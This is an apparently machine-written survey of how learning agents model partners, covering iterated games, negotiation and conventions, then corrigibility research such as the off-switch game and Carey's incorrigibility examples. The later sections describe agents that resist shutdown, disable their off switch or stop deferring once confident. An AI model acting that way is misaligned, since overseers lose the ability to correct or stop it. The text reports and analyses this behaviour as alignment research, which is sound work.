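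Suppose the players move simultaneously, nobody slips and the discount factor is 0.9. Both have cooperated in every round so far. The agent thinks its partner is either an unconditional cooperator or a grim-trigger player, and the record can't separate the two. If the partner is an unconditional cooperator, the agent can defect from now on and earn 5 instead of 3 in every round, a gain of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 points. If the partner plays grim trigger, the agent earns 5 once and 1 in every later round. That is worth 14 points, while continued cooperation is worth 30, so the agent loses 16. If p is the probability that the partner is an unconditional cooperator, a self-interested agent defects only if

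$$20p>16(1-p),\qquad\text{that is, } p>\tfrac{16}{36}\approx 0.444$$

An agent that puts p at 30% and keeps cooperating has good reason not to test its partner, because the test isn't worthwhile by the agent's own beliefs. If the partner is an unconditional cooperator, the agent has still converged too soon in the error sense, since it would defect if it knew. But the pair earns more because the agent doesn't know. They earn a total of 6 points a round from mutual cooperation, and would earn only 5, all going to the agent, if it exploited its partner.

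This defection is hardly a test, because the agent's best move afterwards is to defect again whichever type the partner turns out to be, so the partner's reply provides no useful information. The defection exploits one type of partner and destroys cooperation with the other.

Testing a partner by defecting is more useful if the partner might forgive. Suppose the partner is either an unconditional cooperator or a tit-for-tat player. The agent can defect once, cooperate in the next round while it observes the partner's reply, and then decide how to continue. This gains 18.2 points against an unconditional cooperator and loses only 0.7 against tit-for-tat, so it raises the agent's expected score if the probability p that the partner is an unconditional cooperator is above about 4%. Grim trigger therefore deters such tests much better than tit-for-tat does, although it also lets a single accidental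 defection end the cooperation.

When an agent defects to test its partner, the partner also learns from the defection. If the partner thinks the agent is either selfish or a reciprocator, and that either type makes the wrong move by mistake 10% of the time, a test defection multiplies the odds that the agent is selfish by 9, just as a real betrayal would. A partner that was 90% sure the agent was a reciprocator is 50% sure after one test and 10% sure after two. Two agents that regularly test each other this way can give each other good reason to stop cooperating.

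To avoid this, an agent has to consider what a test would lead to under each of its hypotheses. Carmel and Markovitch designed an agent that does this in *How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally* (1998). It keeps a probability distribution over models of its opponent and looks ahead to judge each action by its long-run contribution to the expected payoff. They returned to the subject in *Exploration Strategies for Model-based Learning in Multi-agent Systems* (1999). In the example above, an agent that looks ahead with p at 30% would expect to lose 5.2 points by defecting, so it would remain uncertain rather than run the test. An agent that explores by choosing the action it has tried least would defect against a long-standing cooperator only because it had never done so before.

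### The Bayesian Reciprocator

An agent that cares about its partner's payoff has less to gain from such tests. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025), built an agent of this kind, the Bayesian Reciprocator. In each game, it chooses the action that maximizes

$$U_i=R_i+\sum_{j\neq i}B_{ij}R_j$$

Here R is the number of points each player gets, and B is the probability agent i assigns to player j also being a Bayesian Reciprocator. An agent counts the other player's points as much as its own if it is sure that player is a Bayesian Reciprocator, and ignores them if it is sure that player is not. The other two main types in the study are selfish players, which count only their own points, and altruists, which count everyone's points equally.

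In one of the study's example games, a player can give up 1 point to give its partner 3. The Reciprocator does so if 3B is greater than 1, meaning that B, its confidence in its partner, must be above one third. It starts at 50%, so it opens with a gift. Its rule doesn't count information as a benefit, but the partner's response to the gift still helps to show what type the partner is.

The Reciprocator can also recover from an accident that would end cooperation in the favour game. Suppose two Reciprocators, Alice and Bob, take turns at this game with a 10% slip rate, and each initially gives the other a 25% chance of being selfish and a 25% chance of being an altruist. Alice accidentally keeps her point on the first turn. Bob's belief that she is a Reciprocator falls from 50% to 17%, so he keeps his point too. Alice can work out that a Reciprocator would have done the same after her first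 move. Bob's refusal makes him less likely to be an altruist but doesn't change the relative odds that he is selfish or a Reciprocator. Her belief that he is a Reciprocator rises to 64%, and she makes a gift. Bob's belief that she is a Reciprocator then returns to 50%, and he makes a gift too.

This works because each agent models the other's beliefs. Without that, Alice couldn't tell a justified refusal from a selfish one. Such reasoning could go on without end (what Alice thinks Bob thinks Alice thinks), so the Reciprocator assumes that both players draw the same conclusions from anything they have both observed.

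If Alice had made one gift before her slip, Bob's belief would have fallen only to 50% and he would have kept giving. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues likewise report that the Reciprocator forgives early errors less than later ones, and they compare this to the importance of first impressions among people.

The Reciprocator identifies selfish players quickly, often after a few interactions, but it takes longer to tell an altruist from another Reciprocator because both start by cooperating. This delay benefits the altruist, because under the formula a Reciprocator that became certain its partner was an altruist would give no weight to the partner's points and would stop giving up its own points to help it. The Reciprocator learns faster when it can watch other players interact, since altruists keep helping players that everyone knows are selfish.

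The researchers tested the Reciprocator on randomly generated games, no two of which were the same. In each game, a player could do nothing or choose from several gifts with different costs and benefits. Some gifts cost nothing, and a Reciprocator prefers giving a free gift to doing nothing at any belief above zero, so even a very distrustful Reciprocator sometimes shows goodwill. A fixed cost of 1 point per gift would have prevented this.

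The researchers then simulated evolution in a population of ten players. At each step, one player either copied another's type, with high earners more likely to be copied, or occasionally switched type at random. With an error rate of 2.5%, Reciprocators were the most common type in the long run if each pair played at least three games; otherwise, selfish players were. In nine-game interactions, Reciprocators did better than selfish players at error rates below about 30%.

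In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Reciprocator competed with always defect, tit-for-tat and several other fixed strategies. The cooperative ones broke down once the error rate exceeded 10%, while the Reciprocator remained ahead at error rates of 20–30%. The Reciprocator treats one defection as weak evidence and weighs it against its other observations, whereas tit-for-tat reacts only to the last move.

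These conditions favour a Bayesian agent, because the Reciprocator's prior covered exactly the types in the tournament and its likelihoods used the true error rate. The Reciprocator was much less robust to players misperceiving what others did than to errors in the actions themselves. In games where everyone could watch everyone else, it tolerated action errors of over 20%, but selfish players won once perception errors reached 7.5%. After a misperception, players have different evidence but each still assumes that the others saw what it saw, so the method for modelling each other's beliefs gives wrong answers.

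### Generosity as exploration

An agent with uncertain beliefs must also decide how generously to act on them. *Inferring to cooperate* (Patra, Sengupta and colleagues, 2024) studies a player that estimates how often its partner cooperates after the player cooperates and after the player defects. The simplest version copies its current best estimates. If it thinks the partner cooperates 80% of the time after cooperation and 30% after defection, it cooperates at the same rates. Other versions are more or less generous, meaning they cooperate more or less often than their estimates suggest.

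Patra and colleagues judged success by whether a strategy could resist invasion by others in an evolving population. The less generous version outperformed a wider range of fixed strategies, while the more generous one was more successful when the benefit of mutual cooperation was high relative to its cost.

Their rules also imply that copying can cause premature convergence. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat, but both players defect in the first round. Starting from a uniform prior, the copying player's best estimate is that its partner never cooperates, whatever the player does. The player therefore never cooperates, its partner does the same, and the estimate stays at zero. The less generous version gets stuck in the same way. The generous version avoids this because it reduces its probability of defecting by a fixed proportion. If that proportion is a quarter, it still cooperates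 25% of the time when its estimate is zero, so it soon discovers that its partner cooperates in return.

### Partners that adapt to the learner

The copying player gets stuck because it stops exploring too early, but continuing to explore isn't always enough. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, proved that no learner can be sure of cooperating well with every partner that adapts to it, even if the partner always forgives. A partner is forgiving if, once the learner commits to one move forever, the learner's long-run average payoff doesn't depend on what it did before.

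The proof uses a game in which two players choose from the same list of moves. Both earn 1 if they choose the same move and 0 otherwise. With ten moves, random choices match one time in ten.

The first case is a learner that eventually settles on one move. Its partner plays at random until the learner has almost certainly settled. From then on, the partner rewards only one particular move. When the learner plays that move, the partner matches it in the next round, and otherwise the partner keeps playing at random. The partner can choose to reward the move that the learner was least likely to settle on. The learner will then usually earn 0.1 points a round, although it could have earned 1 by committing to the rewarded move.

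When a learner never stops exploring, the partner can respond to each new move by playing at random until the learner has very probably switched again, and would start matching only after that. The learner could earn 1 point a round by staying with any move, but it almost never stays long enough to find out. Some learners choose at random whether to settle or keep exploring. With ten moves, a suitable partner can hold even these at least 0.32 points a round below the best fixed move, apart from an arbitrarily small margin.

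Real partners are unlikely to behave like the one in the proof, which knows the learner's algorithm and frustrates the learner despite having no reason to, since they share a goal. For some learners, no computer program could carry out this partner's strategy. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a learner could succeed with every partner that a program can implement. They suggest limiting the problem to partners that adapt rationally given their beliefs about the learner.

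A milder version of the problem arises with ordinary partners. A partner that uses fictitious play responds to the average of all the learner's past actions. If the learner has chosen left 1,000 times, it has to choose right more than 1,000 times before the partner switches. A learner that tried right for 500 rounds would see 500 failures and might reasonably conclude that its partner would never follow. Loftin and Oliehoek show that no fixed length of test is enough against this partner, because the time the partner takes to switch grows with the length of the history.

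The learner may do better if it can first watch others cooperate. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2025), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, consider a newcomer that studies records of games between members of a population. They assume that each member does almost as well as the best single move would have done against its partner's actual play, and that any two members do about as well together as in some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium beats for both players.

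The records are still necessary under these assumptions, because the population may rely on arbitrary conventions. For example, members might start each game with a "handshake", a sequence of moves they use to show their partner what they want. If a newcomer gets the sequence wrong, it looks like an outsider, and the members may protect themselves in a way that never reveals their preferences.

Loftin and colleagues propose that the newcomer imitate a member only until it reaches a good pattern of play with its partner. It then commits to a strategy that lets the partner, by responding as well as it can, get at least as much as it did under that pattern. Since members respond well to whatever they face, the partner should do nearly as well as it would with another member.

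The number of recorded games the newcomer needs grows exponentially with the length of the part it imitates. If each player has two moves, five rounds can unfold in 1,024 ways and ten rounds in about a million. But imitating part of the game is still far better than imitating all of it. If members didn't respond well to other strategies, they might punish one wrong move for the rest of the game, and the newcomer would have to imitate them perfectly. If they didn't cooperate well with each other, the newcomer might not learn how to do better even from unlimited records.

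This result is less useful in the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, so two agents that always defect meet this standard of cooperation, and a newcomer could learn to fit in with them perfectly.

### Preference models in negotiation

In negotiation, agents often need to know what the other side wants as well as what it will do. Suppose a buyer and a seller exchange offers that cover price, delivery date and warranty. If the buyer cares most about delivery and the seller about price, both can gain if each concedes on the issue it cares less about. But Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008) note in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning* that negotiators generally hide their preferences so that others can't exploit them.

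One approach is to make offers that resemble the opponent's own, since the opponent is more likely to accept them. Hindriks and Tykhonov object that this relies on public knowledge of which offers are similar and ignores the opponent's private priorities. Their Bayesian method instead learns how the opponent ranks the options on each issue and how it weights the issues. They keep the number of possibilities manageable by making assumptions about the structure of preferences and how rational negotiators behave.

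Whether such a model becomes more accurate during a negotiation depends on those assumptions. Suppose an agent assumes that its opponent starts with its favourite offer and then concedes steadily. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent expects the first offer to be worth 1 to the opponent and each later offer to be worth 0.05 less than the one before, with normally distributed deviations (standard deviation 0.1). In fact, the opponent repeats its favourite offer every time. The agent is deciding whether that offer is worth 1 to the opponent, which is correct, or only 0.6.

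After four offers, the evidence favours the correct answer by about 485 million to one. The opponent then keeps repeating its offer, and the agent, which expects concessions, takes this as a sign that the opponent likes the offer less. After nine offers, the evidence is evenly balanced, and after the tenth it favours the wrong answer by 22,000 to one. The agent may now propose alternatives it thinks its opponent would like just as much, and the opponent will keep turning them down.

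In this case the agent would have done better to stop learning after the fourth offer. If the opponent had conceded as expected, further offers would have kept improving the model. When the likelihoods are wrong, stopping early can preserve a correct belief that the agent would lose with further updates, but the agent can't tell from its own confidence when to stop.

A single measurement of a model's accuracy could be misleading, because the result would depend on when it was taken. *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*, a survey by Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2016), covers ways to measure the success of opponent models and gives guidelines on which measures suit which type of model. Accuracy matters most while a negotiating agent can still use it, so a model that becomes accurate only after the last useful offer has little value in that negotiation.

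### When fast convergence helps

Sometimes two agents need to make the same choice, and which choice they make matters less. In *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates*, Boutilier (1996) studied agents that share a goal but have to coordinate to reach it. In the simplest case, two agents each go left or right and earn 1 point if they end up in the same place. Each starts with a prior that treats left and right alike and uses the other's past moves to predict its next one. When both options are equally good, the agent chooses at random.

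If two agents both go left in the first round, each expects the other to go left again, and they coordinate from then on. Testing whether right worked equally well would only have lost them points. If they go different ways at first, each switches to match the other, so they miss again in the second round. Each has then seen the other go left once and right once, so both choose at random in the third. They therefore have a 50% chance of coordinating every two rounds, and a 1 in 32 chance of still not having done so after ten rounds. In Boutilier's simulations with ten agents and ten moves, coordination was almost certain by the fourth round.

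Agents take longer to coordinate if they can see only where everyone ends up, not what each agent chose. Suppose an agent that tries to go left sometimes ends up on the right, and vice versa. Boutilier found that the agents coordinated more slowly when they made fewer such errors. Two agents that keep missing each other can get stuck switching at the same time, and an error by one of them can break the cycle, as exploration would.

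Boutilier also wanted agents to settle permanently, so they could stop spending effort on updating their beliefs. This is safe only if they settle based on shared evidence. Suppose one agent is on the left and the other is on the right. If each switches to the other's side and then stops learning, they will remain on opposite sides.

Boutilier avoids this by having both agents ignore what they know about their own intentions and apply the same rule to the result they both see. When the agents end up on different sides, the result is equally likely under a plan to go left and a plan to go right, so they rule out neither. When both end up on the left, they rule out going right, even if both had meant to go right and ended up on the left by accident. In that case their belief about what happened is wrong, but this doesn't matter because they now agree.

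### Agents deployed with different priors

Agents from different developers have no such shared rule unless the developers agree on one. Without one, differences between the agents' priors can prevent cooperation even when each agent would cooperate with a copy of itself.

With a discount factor of 0.9, as before, an agent that expects its partner to play either always defect or grim trigger opens with cooperation if it gives grim trigger more than a one in 17 chance. If two such agents meet and the first puts the chance at 10% while the second puts it at 5%, the first cooperates and the second defects. The first concludes that its partner always defects, and it defects from then on. The second learns that its partner was willing to cooperate, but by then the first has stopped cooperating. The first ends up with 9 discounted points and the second with 14, while cooperation would have given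 each of them 30.

The first agent's developer could have tested it thoroughly against copies of itself and seen only cooperation. But whether an agent cooperates after deployment also depends on what the other agents believe, so developers can't determine this by testing one agent in isolation.

Different priors are more dangerous when agents can make threats. Suppose one agent demands 40 points from another and threatens to destroy 100 of its points if it refuses, which would also hurt the threatening agent. The target gives in only if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that the threatening agent is committed to carrying out the threat. The threatening agent can commit itself, and will do so if it expects the target to give in. It assumes the target puts the chance at 60%, so it commits. The target actually puts the chance at 20% and refuses, so the threatening agent carries out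 the threat. If both agents had known the target's estimate, this wouldn't have happened, because the target would have given in at 60% and the threatening agent wouldn't have committed itself at 20%.

Developers could try to agree on priors before they deploy their agents. In the prisoner's dilemma example, they could agree that every agent must give grim trigger at least a 6% chance. Since this is just over one in 17, all the agents would open with cooperation, and each would lose only 1 point against a partner that always defects. For threats, developers might only need to agree on a rule that calculates a shared probability from evidence available to both agents. Having the agents report their own probabilities wouldn't be enough, because the target would benefit from understating how seriously it takes the threat.

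Such agreements have to cover situations that the developers can foresee, and each developer needs a way to check that the others have kept to them. Checking would be difficult even if every agent had an explicit prior that an auditor could read, and a neural network may not have one.

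## Effects on deference to human overseers

An agent that works for a person has to infer what that person wants, and the person may need to correct it when it gets this wrong. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a 2015 definition by Soares and colleagues, under which a system is corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". One way to make agents corrigible is to keep them unsure what people want, so that they have something to learn from being corrected. An agent whose preference model settles too early can lose this reason to accept correction.

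### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalised this idea as what researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a robot (which can be any AI agent) act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on the human's preferences. The human knows these preferences, but the robot starts with only a prior over them. The robot therefore has a reason to learn them from the human, who has a reason to teach it.

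In one example, the human first makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 points to the human and a staple is worth 0.51. If she were working alone, she would make two staples. If she does that with the robot watching, it might make 90 more, worth 45.9 points. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 points but shows the robot that she has no strong preference. It can then make 50 of each, worth 50 points.

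Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can play optimally using only the current state of the world and its belief about the human's preferences. Its willingness to accept correction therefore depends on that belief, and the game has no separate safeguard if the belief is wrong.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the same approach to a single decision. A robot is considering an action worth U points to the human. U may be negative, and only the human knows its value. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

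A human who makes no mistakes allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so waiting is worth max(U, 0). A robot that doesn't ask has to rely on its average estimate, so the best it can expect is max(E[U], 0). The gain from deferring is the difference:

$$G=\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

If the robot expects the action to be good on average, G is the probability that the action is harmful multiplied by the average harm. G is never negative, and it is positive only if the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative. For a normal belief with a positive mean μ and standard deviation σ,

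$$G=\sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma)-\mu\,\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)$$

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative probability. With a mean of 1, the gain shrinks quickly as the belief narrows:

| Standard deviation | Chance that the action is harmful | Gain from asking | Human error rate at which asking stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 | 22% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 7% |
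| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.004 | 0.4% |

If the robot loses 0.05 points for asking, it asks at standard deviations of 2 and 1 but not at 0.5. The last column is for the case where asking loses no points and the human is equally likely to make a mistake whatever the stakes.

These gains are the robot's own estimates. Suppose its estimate of an action's value has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, but the action is really worth −5. The robot values asking at only 0.004 points, so it acts without asking and loses 5 points, when the human would have stopped it. If the robot is equally confident that a useful action is worth −1, it switches itself off without asking, and the human has no chance to approve the action.

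At 0.004 points, a robot that faces the choice only once is right not to ask. But if one answer settled the question permanently, asking would be worthwhile for a robot that faced the same choice at least 12 times. In that case, a robot that judged each occasion separately would have converged too soon in the stopping sense.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. For a normal belief, the robot's gain from deferring is then

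$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is the slope of that function, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if lightning operated the switch instead of a person. The first is what it gains because the human's choice depends on U, and this term disappears as the variance approaches zero. A robot that is certain of U therefore defers only to a human who never makes a mistake.

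A robot is sometimes right not to defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief the robot may hold and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

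### The argument that deference ends

The essay *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that uncertainty cannot keep a capable agent corrigible. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, where much of the work on assistance games comes from. The argument has four steps:

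1. The agent defers because it is unsure what people want and thinks that they know better.
2. It can remove this uncertainty by collecting evidence, including by watching people.
3. Once it has learned all it can, it has nothing to gain by deferring, so it acts on its own conclusion.
4. If that conclusion is wrong, the agent stops deferring while people still need to correct it.

Suppose an agent thinks that people have one of three goals, each equally likely, and the best outcome for one goal scores 1 on that goal and 0 on the others. If the agent guesses, it expects to score a third. If it lets people shut it down, they will pursue the right goal less skilfully and score, say, 0.6, so deferring is better than guessing. But if the agent avoids shutdown, watches people until it knows their goal and then acts, it expects to score nearly 1. The agent therefore has a reason to resist shutdown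 even before it knows the goal, because it expects to learn it. If people's real goal is not one of the three, the agent could score 0 on that goal, when shutting down would have scored 0.6.

In the off-switch game, a robot that is certain of the human's preferences is indifferent about whether to ask, provided that the human never errs and asking has no drawback. It stops deferring only if asking has a drawback, the human sometimes makes mistakes, or it can get the same information elsewhere. These conditions are easy to meet. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn from those sources, and then decide whether to act.

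### When the agent has learned correctly

An agent that knows what a person wants can sometimes serve them better by disobeying. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives an order in each round, learns about the human's preferences from the orders and decides whether to obey. If the robot's model of the human is correct, acting on its average estimate of her preferences serves her at least as well in every round as always obeying. If she never makes mistakes, the best robot always obeys, because the order is the best action under every set of preferences that remains possible.

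If the human makes mistakes, the robot eventually obeys only the orders that are best for her. In simulations with ten possible actions, the robot's obedience fell as it learned, while its reward rose. Robots with less reliable humans eventually gained more from acting independently, but took longer to do so because mistaken orders are poor evidence of what the human wants.

Falling obedience alone therefore doesn't show whether the robot has learned correctly or something has gone wrong. *Problem of fully updated deference* accepts that an agent would no longer need correction if its prior reliably led it to people's true values. It objects that, as of 2017, nobody had proposed a way to write such a prior that survived criticism. The dispute is mostly about the fourth step, and how likely the agent is to be wrong when it stops deferring.

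### When the preference model is wrong

Milli and colleagues also tested robots that had the wrong list of features, meaning the properties of an action that the human might care about. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the right list, and they still eventually got the full benefit of acting independently. Robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than if they had always obeyed.

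Suppose a robot can drive slowly, at medium speed or fast, and assumes that people want to go either as fast as possible or as slowly as possible. Neither preference makes medium speed the best choice, so if someone orders medium speed because they care about both comfort and punctuality, the robot treats the order as a mistake, however often they repeat it.

Milli and colleagues suggest a test for whether a robot's model of human preferences is missing features. The robot obeys its first few orders and checks whether it can find preferences that explain each order taken separately. A robot with the right features nearly always can, so one that often cannot should keep obeying. In simulations with ten trial orders, this test helped robots with missing features without hindering the others. The test relies on estimating preferences by maximum likelihood, which ignores the prior and chooses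 the preferences that make the orders most probable. Under this method, a wrong assumption about how often the human errs does not change the robot's actions, because it only rescales the estimated preferences.

The test can miss other errors. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that records a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always performs the bad one. When the human chooses the good action, the robot's prediction appears perfect, so it passes the test. If the good action were shutting down, the robot could ignore every shutdown order.

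Carey's main examples concern a robot with an error in its reward function. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 point or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on the human's preferences. There is a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error, in which case the robot values the risky action at 2 or 54. Both figures are higher than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human orders. This loses 50 points in 5% of cases, or 2.5 points on average, while the human can gain at most 2 points in the other cases.

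Carey then adds an off switch and tries several ways of making the robot respect it:

| Version of the game | Best average result for the human |
|---|---|
| No off switch | Below 0 |
| The robot decides whether to obey the switch | Below 0 |
| The robot's code forces it to obey, and it can't avoid the switch | 0.9 |
| The robot's code forces it to obey, but it can avoid the switch | Below 0 |
| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | 0 |
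| As above, with compensation for shutting down, and avoiding the switch costs a little | Above 0 |
| As above, with compensation for shutting down, and avoiding the switch gains a little | Below 0 |

A large reward for shutting down doesn't help because a working robot then shuts down too. Compensation gives the robot the reward it would have expected from continuing, so even a tiny benefit from avoiding the switch can lead the robot to avoid it.

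The faulty robot gives each of the human's two possible preferences a 50% chance, but both favour going ahead, so its uncertainty gives it no reason to stop. Carey built these examples to show what can happen, not to estimate how common such errors are. They show that keeping an agent uncertain is not enough to make it defer, because the possibilities it considers must include some in which the human is right to stop it.

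An agent can also be hard to correct when the true goal is among those it considers. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a human and a robot who take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. At one point, the human's shape requires a block at the side, while the other shape allows one either at the side or on top. The robot assumes that people choose at random between equally good moves, so a block at the side at most doubles the odds of the human's shape. If the robot initially gave that shape a 30% chance, it raises this only to 46% and completes the wrong one. Placing a block on top instead would make the robot more confident in the wrong shape. If the robot starts more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, no move by the human can stop it from building that shape.

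Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot assume that the human chooses moves partly for what they communicate. Someone who wanted the other shape would have put the block on top to remove any doubt, so a block at the side clearly indicates the human's real goal. They prove that in a certain class of games, this reasoning lets the robot identify the goal after one move, whatever it believed before. Earlier researchers worried that such robots would depend too much on people communicating as expected. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robots still respond more readily to people's actions than robots that take those actions at face value. However, the method only helps the robot choose between the goals it already considers.

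### Keeping the agent uncertain

A designer could try to keep the agent uncertain by giving it a broader belief than the evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this in a version of the off-switch game where the robot receives a noisy signal of the human's preferences. Extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to ask, but uncertainty beyond the correct Bayesian level reduced the robot's value to the human. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

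For uncertainty to give an agent a reason to defer, the human must also be able to help resolve it. *Problem of fully updated deference* points out that an agent will average over any uncertainty that no observation can remove. If it can't find out whether people want paperclips or staples, it can make equal numbers of both and may expect to do better than people would on their own. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that observation alone can't identify a person's preferences, so the remaining ambiguity may give an agent no reason to defer.

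A broad prior is also hard to compute with, but *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) shows that an assistant can use one in a fairly complex game. The assistant helps a person build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan. There are more than 10^400 possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier assistance games. A neural network predicts rewards and the person's next moves, and the assistant uses these predictions to plan its own moves.

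In tests with a simulated person, the assistant reduced the number of blocks the person had to place or break from 200 to 158, and the pair completed 80% of the house instead of 71%. It also learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, then removed the rest of the extra blocks after the person broke one. Real participants also needed fewer actions with the assistant than without it.

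PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, performed much worse. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed or broke were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. The most basic version built none of the house, and the best version built about 7%, compared with 27% for AssistanceZero. These results make assistance games look more practical, but they provide little evidence about whether an agent will keep deferring once it is confident, because the game had no off switch and the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant's prior suited them well.

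People's preferences also change, which gives an agent a better reason to stay uncertain. Suppose a robot's belief about the value of an action has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the robot expects the human's preferences to drift enough to add 0.05 to the variance each day. It won't give up 0.05 points to ask today, but it will after ten days, when the standard deviation reaches about 0.87. The robot would still not ask then if it thought preferences never change, or if it could predict exactly how they would change.

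Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, allow the human's preference to change every round. They compare the human and assistant with the best pair of fixed rules, one for how the human acts on each preference and one for how the assistant responds to each action. Their algorithms eventually achieve at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the reward from those rules, and under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more. Halving the average shortfall from this target takes up to 16 times as many rounds, or only about four times as many if the human and assistant agree in advance on a code that links sequences of human actions to assistant behaviour.

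This guarantee covers preferences that change independently of what the assistant does. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on learning when preferences can depend on earlier rounds, as they might if an assistant influences what people want. Their assistant also sees the reward after every round, which shows how well its response served the person. An assistant that relied on the person to point out its mistakes would have much less to learn from.

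### Deference that does not depend on uncertainty

Carey proposes a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately from the rest of the system. The module would override the agent's other decisions and work even if the agent's preference model were badly wrong. But the agent must also have no reason to avoid or remove the module.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, suggest giving shutdown instructions absolute priority. Normally an agent adds up the value of everything an action achieves, so a sufficiently valuable task can outweigh an instruction to stop. They instead use a lexicographic ranking, in which the agent first compares its options by whether they obey the shutdown instruction and considers the task only to break ties. If nobody has told it to shut down, it prefers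 to stay on. Becoming more certain about the task does not weaken this rule, because no amount of task value can override it.

Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that agents would struggle to learn such a ranking from people's choices. Absolute priority might also lead an agent to abandon all useful work to slightly reduce its chance of missing a future shutdown instruction, unless the rule covered only instructions it had already received.

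Benavoli and colleagues prove that when people are less than fully rational, an agent must represent its uncertainty about their preferences to remain under their supervision. They also argue that the usual way of collecting preferences makes people look less rational than they are. Developers often ask people to choose the better of two answers from a language model, with no option to say that they can't compare them. Someone who finds a brief answer and a thorough one incomparable may choose the first one day and the second the next. A model that assumes there is always a best answer will treat the change as a mistake, and the more mistakes it predicts people will make, the less reason it has to defer to them. Letting people decline to choose would avoid this.

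*Problem of fully updated deference* considers a more ambitious solution, in which the agent believes its own reasoning may be flawed in a way that further evidence won't fix. Such an agent would treat an attempt to shut it down as a sign that acting on its final conclusion would be worse than what people would do without it. But an ordinary Bayesian agent would add the attempted shutdown to its evidence, update, and trust the new conclusion. The essay leaves open how to build an agent that reasons differently.

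### Two agents with one overseer

When two agents share an overseer, each one's reason to defer to the overseer depends on what the other agent does. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) studies two robots that can each choose between two actions or let a human choose for them. In one case, the actions might be handling resource X and handling resource Y. If the robots handle different resources, they earn 4 points under one assignment and 1 under the other, but they don't know which is which. They earn 3 points if both handle X and 2 if both handle Y. The paper assumes that a human who makes a mistake chooses the worst option available.

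Given these payoffs, if the robots consider the two divisions equally likely to be right, both ask as long as they expect the human to be right at least two-thirds of the time. If they are 90% sure which division is right, both ask only if they expect her to be right at least about 95% of the time. At that level of certainty, if they expect her to be right between 82% and 95% of the time, one robot asks and the other acts on its own, so growing certainty can leave the human in charge of only half the system.

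Dable-Heath and colleagues found that when robots may have conflicting interests, a robot can become more willing to accept supervision as the human becomes less reliable. They calculated equilibria for fixed beliefs and did not model how the robots learn. Even so, their result suggests that a robot that defers when it works alone may not defer when it works with another robot.

### Overseers who stop checking

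An overseer can also become too certain too early. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026), the human knows what she wants, but the robot knows more about its proposed action. A warehouse robot plans to take an item from a high shelf, and its sensors show that the shelf bracket has partly collapsed, which its operator can't see. She thinks there is a 70% chance that the job is safe and would gain 430 points, and a 30% chance that it is hazardous and would lose 840. Her expected gain is 49 points, so she would let the robot go ahead even if it asked.

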